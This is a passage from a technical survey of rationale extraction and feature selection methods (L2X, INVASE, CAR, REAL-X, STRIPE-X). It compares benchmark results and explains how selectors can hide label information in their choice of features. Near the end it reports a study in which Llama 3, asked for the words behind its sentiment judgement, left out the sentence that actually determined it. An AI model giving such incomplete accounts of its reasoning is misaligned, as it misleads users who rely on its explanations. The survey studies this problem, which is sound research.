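In Syn4, three features matter when X₁₁ is negative (X₁, X₂ and X₁₁) and five matter otherwise (X₃ to X₆ and X₁₁), so no fixed k suits both groups. With k = 4, even a perfect selector would have to include one irrelevant feature in every explanation for the first group, giving an FDR of 25%. In the second group it would have to omit one relevant feature, giving a TPR of 80%. The table compares these limits with Yoon's results, in percent.

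| | Lowest possible FDR, three relevant | Actual FDR | Highest possible TPR, five relevant | Actual TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2X, k = 3 | 0 | 28.9 | 60 | 57.2 |
| L2X, k = 4 | 25 | 39.2 | 80 | 74.9 |
| L2X, k = 5 | 40 | 46.0 | 100 | 84.6 |
| INVASE | 0 | 24.6 | 100 | 100.0 |

The fixed k explains most of what L2X missed in the second group at k = 3 and k = 4. It doesn't explain the errors in the first row, where k = 3 is the right number for the first group but 28.9% of the features L2X chose were still wrong. INVASE can vary how many features it selects, but its FDR in the first group was about the same as that of a perfect selector with k = 4, so it was selecting roughly one feature too many.

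In Syn5, INVASE almost never selected X₁₁ when it was negative. According to Yoon, the predictor didn't need it. The two formulas in Syn5 use different features, so the predictor could tell which formula applied from which features it received. The selector had already used X₁₁ to decide which features to send, but a user reading the explanation would not learn that X₁₁ mattered. This is a mild case of encoding, which a later section covers.

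### Results from other researchers

In *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021), Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues ran both methods on the three switch datasets and recorded how often each selected X₁₁, which is relevant to every prediction. L2X selected it in 24%, 31% and 62% of cases on the counterparts of Syn4, Syn5 and Syn6, and INVASE selected it in 41%, 47% and 38%. The step-by-step method in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) selects X₁₁ first, which gives a more natural account of the prediction.

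*Bayesian Importance of Features (BIF)* (2020) also tested L2X and INVASE, averaging results over five runs. The table compares its scores for recovering the right features with the TPRs from the other two sources. The scores may not be defined in the same way, so comparisons within a row are safer than comparisons between rows.

| Source | Method | Syn4 | Syn5 | Syn6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon | L2X | 79.5 | 74.8 | 83.3 |
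| Yoon | INVASE | 99.8 | 84.8 | 90.1 |
| Jethani and colleagues | L2X | 78.5 | 81.1 | 81.0 |
| Jethani and colleagues | INVASE | 80.6 | 80.4 | 86.3 |
| *Bayesian Importance of Features (BIF)* | L2X | 66.0 | 64.5 | 73.8 |
| *Bayesian Importance of Features (BIF)* | INVASE | 57.3 | 50.0 | 36.1 |

INVASE clearly outperforms L2X in Yoon's results, performs about as well in the second set of results, and does clearly worse in the third. Jethani and colleagues did find that INVASE selected far fewer irrelevant features, with false discovery rates of 1% to 3%, compared with 19% to 22% for L2X.

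Some of the variation may come from the data. The additive formula contains −10 sin(2X₇) in Yoon's version and −10 sin(0.2X₇) in Jethani and colleagues' version. The first goes up and down several times over the range of the data, while the second is almost a straight line and much easier to learn. Settings such as λ and training length probably matter too. *Copula for Instance-wise Feature Selection and Ranking* (2023) proposes another selector and reports that it beats INVASE on Syn5 and Syn6. All of these comparisons come from researchers presenting their own methods, and none is good evidence for a general ranking of L2X and INVASE.

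### Film reviews, digits and patients

Chen and colleagues tested L2X on a convolutional network that classified IMDB film reviews with 90% accuracy. L2X picked ten words from each review, which had 231 words on average. With all other words masked, the network predicted the same class for 90.8% of the reviews. People who saw the ten words agreed with the network's prediction 84.4% of the time, compared with 83.3% for people who read whole reviews. Some readers called a review neutral, and the paper doesn't make clear how those answers were counted.

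In a second test, L2X picked one sentence per review to explain a recurrent network. Given only that sentence, the network made the same prediction as before for about 85% of the reviews, and people agreed with the network's prediction for 77.4%. On images of the digits 3 and 8, four of the 49 patches were enough to preserve 95.8% of a network's predictions. These results show that L2X's selections are usually close to sufficient, but Chen and colleagues report no other explainer's results on the same tasks, so it's hard to tell how difficult the tasks were.

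Yoon tested INVASE on two sets of medical records. MAGGIC has 31 features for each of 40,409 patients with heart failure, and PLCO has 106 features for each of 38,001 people in cancer screening trials. Nobody knows which features matter for each patient, so Yoon measured how well a network could predict death from the selected features. The table gives the AUROC, the probability that the network ranks a randomly chosen patient who died as higher risk than one who did not, where 0.5 is chance.

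| Features used | MAGGIC, 3 years | MAGGIC, 5 years | PLCO, 5 years | PLCO, 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected by INVASE | 0.722 | 0.740 | 0.637 | 0.673 |
| All | 0.720 | 0.730 | 0.629 | 0.657 |
| Selected by the lasso, the same for everyone | 0.692 | 0.709 | 0.623 | 0.656 |
| Selected by L2X | 0.609 | 0.607 | 0.558 | 0.583 |

INVASE's advantage over using all features is small, and for three-year MAGGIC predictions it is well within the reported variation. The comparison also favours INVASE because its selector learned from the same outcomes that the network then had to predict, so the choice of features could itself reveal something about the outcome. A good score therefore doesn't prove that the values of the selected features were responsible for it.

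INVASE's explanations also varied with the patient. Its average probability of selecting a feature was 53% for patients with diabetes and 39% for those without. Yoon and colleagues wanted this flexibility, but the overall average of 42.5% still means about 13 of the 31 features per patient, which is a long list for a doctor to read.

### Explaining a model or building one

The table in the opening section follows Camburu in listing L2X as a post-hoc explainer and INVASE as a model with its own predictor, but either method can be used in both ways, depending on the source of Y. If Y is the output of a target model, the selector learns which features determine that output. If Y is the true label, the selector and predictor together form a self-explanatory model, much like RCNN. Yoon mentions both uses of INVASE.

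The choice greatly affects the explanation. If a selector is trained on the outputs of the earlier sentiment model, which learned to rely only on "bottle", it should pick "bottle", exposing the fault. A selector trained on the reviewers' real ratings should instead pick phrases such as "very good", which explain the ratings but don't help a developer understand the faulty model.

Senetaire and colleagues distinguish four arrangements, according to what the system learns to match and whether it trains a new predictor.

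| Arrangement | Learns to match | Predictor | What it explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free in-situ | true labels | new, trained with the selector | its own predictions |
| Fixed in-situ | true labels | trained earlier, then left unchanged | the predictions of selector and predictor combined |
| Self post-hoc | the target model's outputs | the target model itself | the target model |
| Surrogate post-hoc | the target model's outputs | new, trained with the selector | the target model, through an imitation of it |

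L2X, as Chen and colleagues use it, belongs in the last row. It trains a new network to predict, from masked inputs, the class probabilities that the target model gives to the whole inputs. This avoids running the target model on inputs unlike any it was trained on. But if the new network relies on different features from the target model, the selector will learn to pick the new network's features instead.

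### One likelihood behind the methods

Senetaire and colleagues also show that L2X, INVASE and RCNN, which start from different ideas of what an explanation is, come close to fitting the same statistical model. They call it LEX (Latent Variable as Explanation). It treats the mask z as a hidden variable:

P(y | x) = Σ P(z | x) × E[ P(y | x̃) ]

The sum runs over all masks z. The selector gives P(z | x), x̃ is the input with the masked features filled in, and E averages over the possible fill-ins. A LEX model also needs a way to limit how many features are selected, such as a penalty or a fixed k. Its natural training objective is the likelihood, the probability that the model gives to the observed outputs.

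L2X and INVASE maximise a lower bound on the log-likelihood. The log-likelihood averages the predictions over the masks and then takes the logarithm, while these older methods take the logarithm for each mask and then average, which can never give a larger number. Suppose the selector chooses between two masks with equal probability, and the predictor gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 with one and 0.1 with the other. The log-likelihood is log 0.5 = −0.69, but the average of the logarithms is −1.20. The bound is exact when every mask the selector might draw leads to the same prediction. Senetaire and colleagues average over ten masks before taking the logarithm in their own experiments, which brings the objective closer to the true log-likelihood.

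With the methods in a common form, Senetaire and colleagues could change one part at a time, and they concentrated on how to fill in masked features. L2X and INVASE use zeros. Senetaire and colleagues propose *multiple imputation* instead, which draws plausible values at random, ideally from the distribution of the masked features given the selected ones. These values make it harder for the predictor to detect which features the selector chose, which is easy when the masked features are always zero.

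On the three switch datasets, multiple imputation generally selected better features when the number selected was close to the number that mattered, though its results varied more on one of them. These data suited multiple imputation because the features came from a known normal distribution, so the fill-ins could be drawn from exactly that distribution. In another test on the counterpart of Syn6, Senetaire and colleagues filled in masked features with a constant and tried values from −10 to 9. Selection quality and accuracy both dropped sharply when the constant was below −1 or above 1. Jethani and colleagues had recommended a constant that never occurs in the data, so that the predictor can recognise a masked feature, but that advice worked badly here.

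A harder test placed a handwritten digit next to a picture of a piece of clothing, in random order, with the digit as the label. Any pixel selected in the clothing half was an error. When the models selected about 10% of the pixels, multiple imputation led to fewer of these errors than constant fill-ins, LIME or SHAP. Another test was to detect smiles in photographs of faces, with a box around the mouth as the correct region. Multiple imputation and constant fill-ins performed about equally well on this test in both selection and accuracy.

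## CAR, which selects a rationale for each class

RCNN, L2X and INVASE each select one set of features per input, which is a limitation when a review contains both praise and complaints. Suppose a reviewer gives headphones 4 stars, likes the sound and finds the ear cups uncomfortable. A single rationale may include both remarks without showing which supports the rating, or it may leave out the complaint.

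Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization*, select a separate rationale for each class instead. Their method, CAR (Class-wise Adversarial Rationalization), takes a text and a class and looks for the evidence in the text that supports the class. The rationale is *factual* if the class is the text's true label and *counterfactual* if it is not. For the headphones, the remark about the sound would be the factual rationale and the remark about the ear cups the counterfactual one. (Elsewhere, a "counterfactual explanation" usually describes how an input would have to change to get a different prediction. CAR doesn't do this.)

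### The game for one class

CAR trains two selectors and a discriminator for each class. For the class "positive", they work as follows:

1. The factual selector picks words from positive reviews.
2. The counterfactual selector picks words from negative reviews.
3. The discriminator receives only the picked words and estimates the probability d that they came from the factual selector.

Training rewards the discriminator for correct estimates and both selectors for a high d. The counterfactual selector therefore has to find passages in negative reviews that resemble the evidence in positive ones. For the class "negative", the factual selector reads negative reviews and the counterfactual selector reads positive ones.

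If f(x) and c(x) are the rationales from the factual and counterfactual selectors, the discriminator for the positive class maximises

P(positive) × E[ log d(f(x)) | positive ] + P(negative) × E[ log(1 − d(c(x))) | negative ]

The factual selector maximises E[ d(f(x)) | positive ], and the counterfactual selector maximises E[ d(c(x)) | negative ]. Chang and colleagues use d itself because it converged well in practice, but they also allow other increasing functions of d. Logarithms would give the usual objective of a generative adversarial network, in which one network learns to produce images that another can't distinguish from real ones.

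Both selectors also have to keep down a penalty on length and breaks:

λ₁ |s − α| + λ₂ × (number of breaks)

Here s is the average share of words selected and α is the target share. CAR penalizes any departure from the target, including selecting too few words, whereas RCNN penalizes every selected word. With a target of 10%, CAR's penalty pushes the selector to pick about 15 words from a 150-word review even if the review contains no evidence for the class.

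### Why both selectors pick the same words

Suppose "delicious" occurs in 30% of positive reviews and 10% of negative ones, and there are equally many of each. If both selectors pick the word whenever it occurs, the best possible discriminator gives a rationale containing it a probability of

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75

of being factual. For a rationale without the word, the probability is 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.9), or about 0.44. The factual selector's average reward is then 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.7 × 0.44 = 0.53, and the counterfactual selector's is 0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9 × 0.44 = 0.47. If neither picked anything, both would get 0.5, so the word benefits the factual selector at the other's expense.

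The counterfactual selector should still pick "delicious" wherever it can. If it never did, the discriminator would learn that rationales containing the word are always factual, and the counterfactual selector's reward would fall to 0.7 / 1.7, or 0.41.

Words that are no more common in positive reviews than in negative ones give the factual selector no advantage. If "glass" occurs in 30% of both kinds of review, the counterfactual selector can select it equally often, and the discriminator does no better than chance. If "watery" occurs in 10% of positive reviews and 30% of negative ones, the counterfactual selector can select it in a third of the negative reviews that contain it, which also makes the rates equal. Because the factual selector can select only a limited number of words, it does best with words like "delicious". The counterfactual selector learns to select the same kind of words,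 so it finds the praise in negative reviews.

Chang and colleagues use the same reasoning to argue that the selectors can't use punctuation as a private code for the label, because the counterfactual selector could copy the code. The next section covers such codes.

### The theorem and its assumptions

The paper's theorem has two parts. Let Pᵢ and Qᵢ be the shares of positive and negative reviews that contain word i, and let pᵢ and qᵢ be the shares in which the factual and counterfactual selectors show it. Given the best discriminator and any factual selector, the best counterfactual selector has

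qᵢ = min(pᵢ, Qᵢ)

It matches the factual selector's rate until it runs out of negative reviews that contain the word.

The other part describes the factual selector when the limit on length is tight. It chooses a fixed set I of words, shows them whenever they occur and shows nothing else. Every word in I is more common in positive reviews than in negative ones, and the set maximises

E[ h( P(x_I | positive) / P(x_I) ) | positive ]

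where x_I records which words of the set a review contains. If h is the logarithm, this is the positive class's term in the mutual information between those words and the label, the quantity that L2X maximises for all classes together. CAR's choice of h(x) = x gives a related measure.

The proof treats a review as an unordered collection of words. It assumes that words occur independently within each class, that the selectors choose each word independently, and that a convexity condition holds, which Chang and colleagues say their choice of h meets. If the length limit doesn't fit a whole set of words, one word may be selected only part of the time. The theorem covers two classes and describes the best strategies, but it doesn't show that training finds them.

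A negative review may contain "good" only in the phrase "not good". The counterfactual selector can select "good" and leave out "not". The discriminator receives only the selected words, so it can't detect the omission. The selection then looks like evidence for a positive rating, although the reviewer offered none.

### Results on Amazon, beer and hotel reviews

Chang and colleagues compared CAR with RCNN, which they call RNP, and with a post-hoc method. The post-hoc method trains a classifier on whole reviews, then trains one selector per class to raise the fixed classifier's score for that class. All three used recurrent networks of the same design.

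The Amazon data consisted of book and electronics reviews with 2 or 4 stars, which are more likely to be mixed than those with 1 or 5. For testing, Chang and colleagues looked for reviews with the headings "pros:" and "cons:" and counted the first 100 tokens after each heading as the correct rationale. The beer and hotel data had human annotations of each aspect's factual rationales only. The table gives F1 scores for factual rationales, with about 20% of the text selected for Amazon and 10% for beer.

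| Reviews | RCNN | Post-hoc selectors | CAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, books | 29.5 | 39.8 | 43.6 |
| Amazon, electronics | 31.3 | 38.8 | 46.4 |
| Beer, appearance | 56.2 | 50.4 | 59.9 |
| Beer, aroma | 57.3 | 39.8 | 40.1 |
| Beer, palate | 47.5 | 29.4 | 50.9 |

CAR also did best on all three hotel aspects (location, service and cleanliness). Chang and colleagues suggest that CAR did badly on beer aroma because the annotated passages often mix praise and criticism. When selecting positive evidence, CAR leaves out the criticism and fills its quota with praise for other aspects. Its low aroma score brings its average over the three beer aspects (50.3) below RCNN's (53.7).

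The beer scores provide little evidence about performance on negative reviews, since 923 of the 936 reviews annotated for appearance were positive. Chang and colleagues also chose each method's settings by its score on the annotated test reviews, which somewhat inflates all the scores.

Counterfactual rationales could be evaluated automatically only on the Amazon data. CAR's rationales were slightly more precise than those of the post-hoc method, at 72.2% against 70.2% for books and 76.4% against 72.6% for electronics. But CAR selected less text and missed more of the annotated passages, so its F1 scores were lower, at 31.5 against 47.4 for books and 23.1 against 30.7 for electronics.

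Chang and colleagues then showed the rationales to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, with all other words blocked out. For beer and hotels, the workers had to guess both the aspect and the sentiment, so random guessing would succeed 16.7% of the time. A counterfactual rationale counted as a success if the worker chose the right aspect and the opposite of the true sentiment. The table gives the success rates in percent, based on 100 reviews per aspect.

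| Aspect | RCNN, factual | Post-hoc, factual | CAR, factual | Post-hoc, counterfactual | CAR, counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer, appearance | 54 | 46 | 59 | 28 | 41 |
| Beer, aroma | 57 | 44 | 42 | 24 | 13 |
| Beer, palate | 50 | 35 | 68 | 25 | 43 |
| Hotel, location | 66 | 55 | 74 | 34 | 41 |
| Hotel, service | 71 | 76 | 78 | 35 | 36 |
| Hotel, cleanliness | 40 | 24 | 52 | 6 | 8 |

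CAR's factual rationales did best on every aspect except aroma, although its lead on service is too small to mean much with 100 reviews. Its counterfactual rationales did worse than random guessing on aroma and cleanliness. For cleanliness, 62% of the counterfactual rationales conveyed the opposite sentiment, but workers recognised the aspect in only 13% of cases. Chang and colleagues point out that remarks about cleanliness are usually short and one-sided, so a review may contain nothing to select as a counterfactual rationale.

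Even a rationale that Chang and colleagues present as a success has this problem. For a beer rated well for appearance, the counterfactual rationale was "really light body like water", but the reviewer was describing how the beer feels in the mouth, not how it looks.

Misleading people is also a questionable test of a counterfactual rationale. The instructions warned workers that the blocked words might include a negation, as when "This is not bad" becomes "is bad". A selector can therefore score as well by hiding "not" as by finding a real complaint.

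### Labels, training and the number of classes

CAR needs the true label of every training text, because the label determines which selector processes it. In practice, the two selectors for a class are one network, which takes the label as an extra input that switches it between factual and counterfactual mode. All classes share one discriminator.

At test time the label is unknown, so CAR runs every class's selector in factual mode. Chang and colleagues justify this by arguing that both modes pick the same words at equilibrium. But during training, the positive selector's factual mode receives only positive reviews, while at test time it also receives negative ones. If training doesn't reach the equilibrium, the selector may choose words poorly from the negative reviews.

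CAR has no predictor like RCNN's. A user could classify a review by checking which of its rationales the discriminator rates as more likely to be factual, but Chang and colleagues don't report how accurate this would be.

It is also hard to know when to stop training CAR. With RCNN, a developer can stop when accuracy on held-out reviews no longer improves. CAR's objective isn't accuracy, and the held-out reviews had no annotated rationales, so Chang and colleagues fixed the number of passes through the data in advance at about 15, roughly what RCNN needed.

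With C classes, the full game has C factual selectors, C counterfactual selectors and C discriminators. Sharing networks reduces this to C selectors and one discriminator, but Brinner and Zarrieß still found a separate selector for each class impractical on a ten-class task. They used one BERT model to produce the rationales for all classes.

### What distinguishes the classes, and what a classifier used

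Because CAR learns from true labels, its rationales show which text distinguishes the classes in the data, not what any particular classifier used.

Chang and colleagues mention that CAR can also explain a target model if the model's predictions replace the true labels. Even then, CAR never runs the target model on a rationale. Suppose a model relies only on the word "bottle", and "bottle" and "cap" always appear together in reviews. Both words are equally good at distinguishing the reviews that the model classifies as positive, so CAR may select "cap", even though masking it would not change any prediction.

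The post-hoc baseline avoids this by running the fixed classifier on the selected words. MaRC, introduced in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (Brinner and Zarrieß, 2023), also does this. It trains no selector and instead uses gradient descent to adjust a mask over the words of one text until the classifier gives one chosen class a high score on the kept text and a low score on the rest.

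What MaRC highlights depends on which score it maximises. Evidence for other classes lowers the probability of the chosen class, so maximising that probability finds *class-discriminative* text, which indicates only the chosen class. Maximising the class's own score, before the model compares it with the others, finds *class-indicative* text, which may also support other classes. In a photograph of an animal, MaRC highlighted only the head and tail, which set the species apart, when it maximised the probability. When it maximised a mixture that gave most weight to the class's own score, it highlighted all the parts that indicated the species. Both maps describe the same classifier, so a user has to know which score was used to interpret a map correctly.

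On film reviews, MaRC's rationales matched human annotations with a word-level F1 score of 0.473, compared with at most 0.436 for LIME, Shapley values and the other explainers tested. However, MaRC can take two to three minutes to explain one BERT prediction.

### Later class-wise and multi-aspect models

Brinner and Zarrieß compared RTP, their transformer that masks its own input separately for each class, with their BERT version of CAR. They tested both on film reviews and on abstracts from invasion biology. The classes for the abstracts are ten hypotheses, and one abstract may address several. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when the words a person marked rank nearer the top.

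| Method | Biology abstracts | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.220 | 0.316 |
| Selector and predictor, as in RCNN | 0.272 | 0.516 |
| CAR | 0.314 | 0.384 |
| RTP | 0.445 | 0.567 |
| Model trained on human annotations | 0.557 | 0.670 |

CAR beat the RCNN design on the dataset where a text could belong to several classes but did much worse on film reviews, which have only one label each. RTP did better than both on both datasets. But RTP cannot fully replace CAR, because it trains masks to find evidence only for a text's true classes. For the other classes, its objective only penalises selecting many words, so it is not directly trained to find the complaints in a positive review.

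*Rationalization through Concepts* (Antognini and Faltings, 2021) divides the evidence by topic instead of by class. Its model, ConRAT, extracts several fixed-length snippets from a review and selects which to use. It computes a score for each class from each snippet and adds the scores across snippets with learned weights, so a user can see how much each snippet contributed to the prediction. Penalties discourage snippets that overlap or have similar content.

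On Amazon electronics reviews, ConRAT scored higher than CAR on factual rationales (an F1 of 36.6 against 24.2) but lower on counterfactual ones (23.6 against 32.2). In Chang and colleagues' own test on electronics, CAR's factual score had been twice its counterfactual score. The two tests differed in how much text counted as correct and in how the models selected text, and CAR's results evidently depend on such details.

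On beer reviews, Antognini and Faltings trained ConRAT only on the overall rating, then matched its snippets to the five aspects by hand. With 20-word snippets, ConRAT's average F1 score was 44.9, compared with 34.8 for the best competing model, which they trained separately on each aspect's ratings. This comparison did not include CAR. ConRAT scored 44.9 when it kept the five most distinct of ten snippets, but 32.8 when it started from twenty.

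*MARE* (Jiang, Duan and colleagues, 2024) trains one BERT model for all aspects, using the rating for each. It adds a special token to the text for each aspect and uses that token to select the aspect's words. A mask stops words selected for different aspects from exchanging information. A word can belong to several aspects, whereas some earlier models, such as MTM, made the aspects compete for each word. MARE can also select nothing for an aspect that a review doesn't mention, which would have helped CAR with cleanliness.

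MARE's average F1 score was 83.1, compared with CAR's 50.3, at roughly the same rationale length as in CAR's beer test. But MARE uses BERT, while CAR uses a small recurrent network. YOFO, an earlier BERT model by the same team that handles one aspect at a time, scored 79.5, so treating the aspects together accounts for at most a small part of the gap. On hotel reviews, the two BERT models were almost equal, at 56.7 for MARE and 56.0 for YOFO.

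MARE also keeps every word until the ninth layer, so its predictions, like PLMR's, may depend on words outside the rationale. It selects a rationale for each aspect but not for each class, so if a reviewer likes a beer's colour and dislikes its foam, MARE still selects a single rationale for appearance.

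## How a trained selector can mislead, and the proposed repairs

RCNN's predictor receives only the rationale, but the rationale doesn't necessarily explain the prediction, because the selector reads the whole text and can act on words that it doesn't pass on. Dai and Goebel still argued in 2026 that such rationales are faithful because the predictor receives nothing else, which leaves out the selector's influence.

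Camburu shows the problem with a small model that follows four rules, checked in this order:

| If the text contains | The selector passes on | The model returns |
|---|---|---|
| "very good" | "very" | 1 |
| "not good" | "not" | −0.8 |
| "good" | "good" | 0.8 |
| none of these | nothing | 0 |

For "The movie is not good.", the rationale is "not" and the prediction is −0.8. The predictor never receives "good", but the selector would not have selected "not" if "good" were absent. A user who trusts the rationale would wrongly conclude that "not" alone makes a review negative. When the whole model, including the selector, runs on the single word "not", only the last rule applies and the model returns 0. The rationale S fails the test m(S) = m(x), so it is not a sufficient subset.

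Camburu considers this check crucial before anyone relies on such a model's rationales. It takes one extra run of the model per input. It has to cover every input of interest, because a model that misbehaves on one input can behave properly on another, as this one does on "The movie is good."

Some misleading rationales pass the check. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a selector that outputs a period whenever the prediction is positive and a comma whenever it is negative. The predictor can recover the answer perfectly from the punctuation mark. If the selector also outputs a period when its only input is a period, then m(S) = m(x). The period is sufficient for this model, but it doesn't explain why the review is positive.

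### Information in the choice of words

The period and the comma are a case of *encoding*, in which the selector passes information to the predictor through which features it selects. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, turn this into an exact condition. A selector encodes if, for some rationales that it actually produces,

P(y | x_S, the selector chose S) ≠ P(y | x_S)

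Here x_S stands for the values of the selected features, and y is the true label or, if the aim is to explain a model, the model's output. The right side uses only the selected values, while the left side also uses the fact that the selector chose those features. Suppose half of all reviews are positive and every review contains both periods and commas. Finding a period then leaves the probability of a positive label at 0.5, but learning that the selector chose the period raises it to 1.

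Encoding can also use meaningful features. Take the review "My day was terrible, but the movie was not great." In general, "terrible" is a stronger sign of a negative review than "not great". A selector can predict from "not great" that the review is negative, then select only "terrible", which describes the day. The rationale looks reasonable but omits the words that determined it.

Jethani and colleagues prove that the training objective favours encoding when the selector and predictor learn together under a penalty that grows with the number of selected features. If the features fully determine the label and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution selects at most one feature per input. The selector can classify the input itself, assign one feature to each class, and select the feature assigned to its answer. In their test on handwritten digits, L2X classified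 96.0% of the images correctly while showing the predictor a single pixel of each.

The selector can also encode uncertain predictions in its choice of mask. Eleven features allow 2,048 different masks, and the predictor can learn a separate set of class probabilities for each.

*Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning* uses an even smaller example to show how much information a mask can carry. Two features are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the label is their sum.

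| x₁ | x₂ | What the selector shows | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | x₁ = 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | x₂ = 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | x₂ = 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | nothing | 0 |

The predictor receives a different input for each row, so it can always give the right sum and could also reconstruct both features. Yet the selector reveals an average of only 0.75 features out of 2. This would be impossible if the selection conveyed information only through the revealed values, because the sum of two independent numbers depends on both.

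The paper calls the problem *leakage* and proves when a selector avoids it. The probability of choosing a set S must depend only on the values of the features in S. If changing a hidden feature can change the selection, the selection may reveal something about that feature. This condition is stricter than that of Puli and colleagues because it also rules out selections that reveal hidden features unrelated to the label.

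### Training the predictor on random masks

A private code works only if the predictor can learn it. Jethani and colleagues therefore designed REAL-X, in which the predictor never trains on the selector's choices. For each training example, a coin toss decides whether to keep or mask each feature, and the predictor Q learns to predict the label from whatever remains. If R is the random set, Q maximises

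E[ log Q(y | x_R) ]

Meanwhile, the selector learns to choose the set S that maximises

E[ log Q(y | x_S) − λ|S| ]

The second objective is close to INVASE's, but the predictor can no longer learn from the selector to output "seven" whenever a certain pixel is selected. Because the predictor is trained on random combinations of pixels, it can learn to use only the information in that pixel's value.

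EVAL-X uses the same idea to test other selectors. It trains a separate network on randomly masked inputs and measures how accurately this network predicts the label from a selector's rationales. If a selector has been encoding the label in its choice of features, accuracy should fall sharply when EVAL-X replaces the selector's own predictor. An older test, ROAR, trains its evaluating network on the selector's own masked inputs, so that network can learn the code too.

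Jethani and colleagues compared REAL-X with L2X, INVASE and BASE-X, a control that uses REAL-X's optimisation but trains the selector and predictor together. The table gives percentage accuracy on the digit images. A model that saw every pixel reached 97.8%.

| Method | With its own predictor | With EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | 93.8 | 86.7 |
| BASE-X | 92.8 | 56.9 |
| INVASE | 93.1 | 50.3 |
| L2X, one pixel | 96.0 | 11.4 |

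L2X's accuracy with EVAL-X is about what guessing among ten digits would give. On chest X-rays, where the task was to recognise an enlarged heart, L2X's accuracy fell from 75.0% to 54.0% and BASE-X's from 74.3% to 51.7%, close to chance. Two radiologists ranked the four methods' selections on 50 of these X-rays by whether they showed enough for a diagnosis. REAL-X ranked best, with an average rank of 1.08, followed by BASE-X at 2.29, INVASE at 2.85 and L2X at 3.57.

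On the three synthetic datasets in which the feature X₁₁ determines which formula produces the label, REAL-X selected X₁₁ every time, whereas L2X and INVASE often left it out. But between 3% and 11% of the features REAL-X selected were irrelevant, a higher share than for INVASE.

The comparison favours REAL-X somewhat, because its predictor is trained the same way as EVAL-X, the network that scores it. Random masks also differ greatly from the masks that selectors produce. For a 784-pixel image, a random mask keeps 392 pixels on average, with a standard deviation of 14, so a mask that keeps only 40 practically never occurs in training. Jethani and colleagues compared EVAL-X with separate networks trained for each subset and found similar scores, but this check is hard to run for more than a few subsets.

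### A hidden switch

REAL-X prevents the predictor from learning a code, but the selector can still base its choice on features it does not select. In an example from Puli and colleagues, three features a, b and c are independent coin tosses. The label equals a with probability 0.9 if c is 1, and equals b with probability 0.9 if c is 0. The feature c therefore determines whether a or b predicts the label, but does not by itself make either label more likely.

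Suppose the selector shows a when c is 1 and b when c is 0, and never shows c. Given only that a is 1, the probability that the label is 1 is 70%, because half the time the label depends on b instead. The probability rises to 90% once we also know that the selector chose a, because that choice reveals that c is 1. The selector therefore encodes information about the label in its choice of which feature to show.

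Jethani and colleagues give a similar medical example. If a patient with chest pain has an abnormal level of troponin, a marker of heart injury, a heart scan is the best guide to the risk of death. If the level is normal, a chest X-ray may be more informative. A selector that shows only the relevant image leaves out the troponin level, which is what makes that image relevant.

EVAL-X doesn't reliably expose this. Its score can be the average log probability that the evaluating network gives to the label, where higher is better. The table shows the scores a perfect network would give in the coin-toss example.

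| What the selector shows | Encodes? | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| c, and whichever of a and b matters | no | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| only whichever of a and b matters | yes | −0.44 | −2.48 |
| always a | no | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| always c | no | −0.69 | −0.69 |

A selection that doesn't encode gets the best score, and Puli and colleagues prove that this always holds for EVAL-X. But if a selector may show only one feature, the encoding selection scores higher than those that don't encode. A penalty on each feature can have the same effect. In the example, also showing c raises the score by 0.12, so REAL-X would leave c out if the penalty λ were above 0.12.

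Puli and colleagues observed this in practice. When they limited REAL-X to one feature on simulated data with a switch, it made the same selections as an encoding selector on at least 80% of inputs. They also built images from four patches, two plain colours and two photographs of cats or dogs. The colour determined which photograph set the label. When limited to one patch, REAL-X always selected the photograph that set the label and left out the colour.

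Their own score, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty from EVAL-X:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α × I(choice of S; y | x_S)

The last term is the mutual information between the label and whether the selector chose S, given the selected values. It is zero exactly when the selector does not encode. With α = 20, which Puli and colleagues use, the score of the encoding selection in the table drops far below the scores of the selections that do not encode. When there are two equally common labels, any score below −0.69 is a sign of encoding.

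STRIPE-X needs accurate probability estimates. With a large α, a small error in the last term can give a non-encoding selector a poor score, while a small α may let an encoding selector score well. STRIPE-X evaluates selectors rather than training them, though Puli and colleagues suggest using it as a training objective.

They also used STRIPE-X to evaluate explanations written by a language model, Llama 3. They gave the model reviews such as "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow." followed either by "That is it" or by an instruction to reverse the adjectives. They asked it for the sentiment and for all the words on which it had based its choice. In more than 70% of cases, Llama 3 listed the adjective that described the film but omitted the added sentence that determined which adjective applied. Its STRIPE-X score was −2.78. No selector and predictor had been trained together,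 so encoding doesn't require a jointly learned code.

Before REAL-X, Mo Yu and colleagues proposed another remedy in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019). They added a *complement predictor*, a third network trained to predict the label from the text the selector rejects, and rewarded the selector when this network failed. A selector that showed only a period would lose this reward, because the rejected text would still contain all the praise. They reported that their model remained accurate while its rationales became more comprehensive.

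However, the complement predictor can't detect a hidden switch. In the coin-toss example, when the selector shows a, the label depends on a, so the rejected features b and c don't help predict it. The complement predictor therefore fails, and the selector gets its full reward while still encoding. Puli and colleagues prove that ROAR, which also evaluates a selection by how well the remaining features predict the label, gives this selector the best possible score.

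*Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning* removes the cause, by keeping the selector from seeing a feature before selecting it. Its method, SUWR (sequential unmasking without reversion), works in steps:

1. Start with every feature masked.
2. Decide whether to stop, using only the values revealed so far.
3. If not, choose one or more further features to reveal, again using only those values. Never mask a revealed feature again.
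4. Repeat until the method stops or reaches a fixed number of steps, then predict from the revealed features.

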